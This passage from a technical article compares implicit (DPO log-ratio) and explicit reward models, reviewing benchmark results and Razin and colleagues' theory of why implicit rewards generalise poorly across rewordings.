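Some evidence from 2024 favoured the implicit reward. Liu and colleagues compared 13-billion-parameter models trained on the same preference data, either with DPO or as explicit reward models. The table gives their average percentage accuracy on RM-Bench for four training sets.

| Score | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
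| Log ratio, with reference | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| Tuned model's log-likelihood, no reference | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |

The log ratio was ahead on all four, and without the reference the same models scored around chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the advantage came from the reference. Their benchmark pairs every style of correct response with every style of incorrect one, so a baseline that removes some of the effect of style would be especially useful there.

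More recent results favour explicit models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests whether a reward model can identify which response suits a particular request. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles and then a prompt to suit each one. In a task about defining armed robbery, a short, formal response matches a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one matches a request for an explanation that teenagers could follow at a safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets.

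| Model | Type of reward | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Best of four identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Guessing | – | 50 | 25 |

The two Tulu models share the same underlying network, so the 7.3-point gap between them is better evidence about the effect of reward type than the 14.6-point gap between the Tulu DPO model and Skywork's model. The latter two also differ in their starting model.

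Each of the four responses in a set is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to the others. A model that ranked the four in the same order for every prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on picking the best. A general preference for long or polished responses therefore can't raise a model's score. The Tulu DPO model is only about 5 points above this level.

Zhou and Li also tested whether the rankings were consistent by rewording each prompt twice and counting how often a model put all four responses in the same order every time. The two implicit models they tested did so 56% and 59% of the time, compared with 58% for Skywork's and well under 1% for random orders. The implicit rewards seem to rank the responses consistently, but mostly by something other than the requested style.

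The reference model may be part of the problem. It already follows instructions, so a request for a short legal definition should make the short, formal response more probable even before preference training. If preference training raises that probability only a little, subtracting the reference model's log probability removes most of the evidence that the response suits the request. Zhou and Li did not score the DPO model without its reference, which would help test this. Their prompts and responses also all come from language models, so the ranking of reward models might differ on text from real users.

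### How training on one response changes the reward of another

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, propose a different explanation. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss function, so only the way of computing the reward differed. They argue that an implicit reward depends more heavily on the particular tokens in a response than an explicit one does.

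Their argument starts from a single training step on a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The question is how this step changes the reward of some other response z to a prompt x′. To keep the formulas manageable, they assume that training does not change the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers h that it computes from a text. Only the final layer learns. For an explicit reward model,

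change in r(x′, z) = ηg × h(x′, z) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

Here η is the size of the training step, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward of z rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. These representations are known to reflect meaning, so the reward can rise even if z and y⁺ share no words.

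For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in z with a token in the training responses:

change in r(x′, z) ≈ ηgβ² × [sum over pairs with y⁺ of ρ × (similarity of contexts) − the same sum for y⁻]

The similarity of contexts is the product of the two representations just before the tokens in question. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves. For a token a in z and a token b in the training response,

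ρ = (1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The overlap is the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's probability in a's place times its probability in b's place. When the two tokens match, ρ is positive, and training on y⁺ raises the reward of z if the contexts are similar. When the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

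An example with invented probabilities illustrates the effect. The prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and every answer is one token long. The chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected one is "no".

| Answer | Probability before the step | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Net effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
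| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The training step raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "no", as intended. But it also lowers the probability of "certainly", which means the same as "yes", because the answers share a fixed total probability. "Certainly" falls by exactly as much as "nope", so the step does not separate the two. An explicit reward model could separate them, provided its representation of "certainly" resembles that of "yes".

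### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that this continues throughout training if the internal representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both types of model can fit the training data perfectly, and the training steps are small enough. The test responses are also single tokens, none of which appeared as a response in training.

Under these conditions, the implicit model's accuracy on the test responses is exactly 0.5 throughout training. The final layer has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With single-token responses, the difference between two implicit rewards depends only on how the two tokens' rows have changed since training began. The rows of tokens that never appear as training responses do not change, so the two rewards are always tied, and a tie counts as half correct. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly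 at least the pairs that the widest-margin line between chosen and rejected training responses ranks correctly. How many pairs that is depends on how well the representations capture the relevant meaning.

The theorem assumes much stricter conditions than real training, which changes the representations and uses long responses made largely of familiar tokens. It isolates one mechanism, and experiments are needed to measure how much that mechanism matters.

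In the first such experiment, Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters of four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion, on prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask whether a model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit models both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of these responses, explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, while implicit models scored about 0.02.

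An accuracy of 0.02, far below the 0.5 in the theorem, means that these models almost always preferred the wrong response. A failure to carry over what they had learned would not explain this by itself, but the choice of words may. Both of the reworded agreeing responses begin with "My", as in "My response would be certainly", as did half of the rejected responses in training and none of the chosen ones. An implicit model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" at the start of a response would penalise the reworded agreement. That fits the theory, which predicts that shared tokens transfer rewards between responses, but a different set of paraphrases might have given a much less extreme result.

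### Rewordings and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses. Both types fitted the training data almost perfectly. The table gives each type's average accuracy on new pairs.

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 0.752 | 0.646 |
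| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| **Average of the three rewordings** | **0.665** | **0.602** |
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| **Average of the three new domains** | **0.621** | **0.720** |

Explicit models did better on chat responses in every wording, and implicit models did better on two of the three tests from other domains. Razin and colleagues read the chat results as support for their theory, but the drops in accuracy after rewording support it less. If implicit models depend more on exact wording, paraphrasing should hurt them more, but it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only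 3 for the implicit ones. The researchers answer that the original test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, so the implicit models had lost much of their accuracy before any paraphrasing. This is plausible, but it makes the gap on the original wording the main evidence, and that gap could have other causes.

A second set of models, trained on mathematics problems from RewardMATH, gives a clearer result. The explicit and implicit models both scored 0.97 on new problems from the same source. On RewardBench mathematics, the explicit models scored 0.988 and the implicit ones 0.515. Razin and colleagues classify the move to RewardBench as a change of wording because the subject is the same. But the RewardBench pairs compare a reference solution with a model's incorrect one, so they may differ from the training pairs in style as well as in individual words. The same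 test had favoured implicit models by 22 points after training on chat data, so neither type of reward is consistently better at judging mathematics.

It is still unclear why implicit models did better in new domains. For code, part of the reason might be how the two rewards are computed. When two programs are identical up to a faulty token, the log ratios of the earlier tokens cancel, and the comparison depends only on the fault and what follows it. An explicit model has to detect the same fault in a single representation of the whole program.

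Razin and colleagues also tested reward models trained to answer whether a response is correct, with the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on UltraFeedback, these models scored 0.714 on the original wording, 0.666 on rewordings and 0.616 in new domains, close to the explicit models' scores. They also turn a token's probability into a score, but that token is a verdict on the response rather than part of it. The weakness on chat responses therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens, not from using probabilities.

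Tests of publicly released models give less consistent results. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, changed the chat responses in RM-Bench in several ways and measured how far each reward model's confidence in the correct response fell. They divided the average fall by its standard deviation to get an effect size. Of the 21 explicit reward models, 17 showed a significant loss of confidence when words were replaced with synonyms, and 18 did when the responses were translated. Of the two implicit models, Tulu-2-DPO-13B showed no significant loss from either change, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct lost confidence from both, with effect sizes of 0.27 for synonyms and 0.46 for translation. Its losses were larger when the responses became longer (0.77) or gained formatting (0.91).

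Two implicit models are too few to support conclusions about implicit models in general, and these two differ from the explicit ones in their starting models and training data. Razin and colleagues held both constant, so their comparison is better evidence of the effect of the reward's form. Zang and colleagues' results show that other differences between models can matter more than the reward's form, and that explicit reward models are often sensitive to wording too.

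### Do implicit models have to learn to write good answers?

Other researchers had suggested a simpler reason for the gap. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability, so an implicit model is trained to write good responses as well as to recognise them. For many tasks, writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one. An explicit model only has to check answers, so its task might be easier to learn.

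Razin and colleagues show that the conclusion doesn't follow. They prove that an implicit model can give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the factor is about 148. If the reference model had one chance in a billion of writing a correct answer, the tuned model could rank every pair correctly and still have only about one chance in seven million.

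The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. But when the implicit model had to write a route for each network, it never produced a valid one, even for the networks it had trained on.

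This is strong evidence that a model can learn to check by log ratio without learning to write. The extra burden may still slow learning on some natural tasks, since the proof shows only that a suitable model exists and the experiment covers one artificial problem. The result fits the explanation based on shared tokens. Every route, valid or not, is an arrangement of the same ten numbers, so the test contains no unfamiliar words that could mislead an implicit model.

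### Training without a reference

The gap might also come from subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood, which an explicit reward model doesn't do. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained implicit models on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the plain log-likelihood, log P(y | x), as the reward. These models were still less accurate than explicit ones on chat responses and their rewordings, and still as good or better in new domains.

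Their theory predicts this. The reference model doesn't change during training, so its log-likelihood for any given response is fixed. A training step therefore changes the log ratio by exactly as much as it changes log P(y | x). The reference can affect how much weight a training pair receives, because it helps determine which pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. But raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from "certainly" with or without a reference.

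This is compatible with RewardBench, where leaving out the reference lowered performance by an average of 11.6 points. Lambert and colleagues used models that had been trained with a reference and dropped it only when scoring. DPO had trained those models to get the log ratio right, so nothing in the training had corrected for the reference model's own preferences among responses. Dropping the reference put those preferences back into the score. In the earlier example, it would bring back the longer reply's 40-point disadvantage.

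A model trained on plain log-likelihood has to overcome the disadvantage of longer replies during training. If people preferred the longer reply, the loss stays high until the model gives it a higher probability than the shorter one. The final score therefore already adjusts for length, at least for responses like those in the training data, so it doesn't need a baseline added.

An evaluator using a released DPO model should therefore compute the log ratio against the reference model its developers used. If that reference is unknown, RewardBench's results suggest that the tuned model's raw log-likelihood is safer than a log ratio with a guessed reference. Neither method removes the effect of shared tokens, which training has already built into the tuned model's weights.
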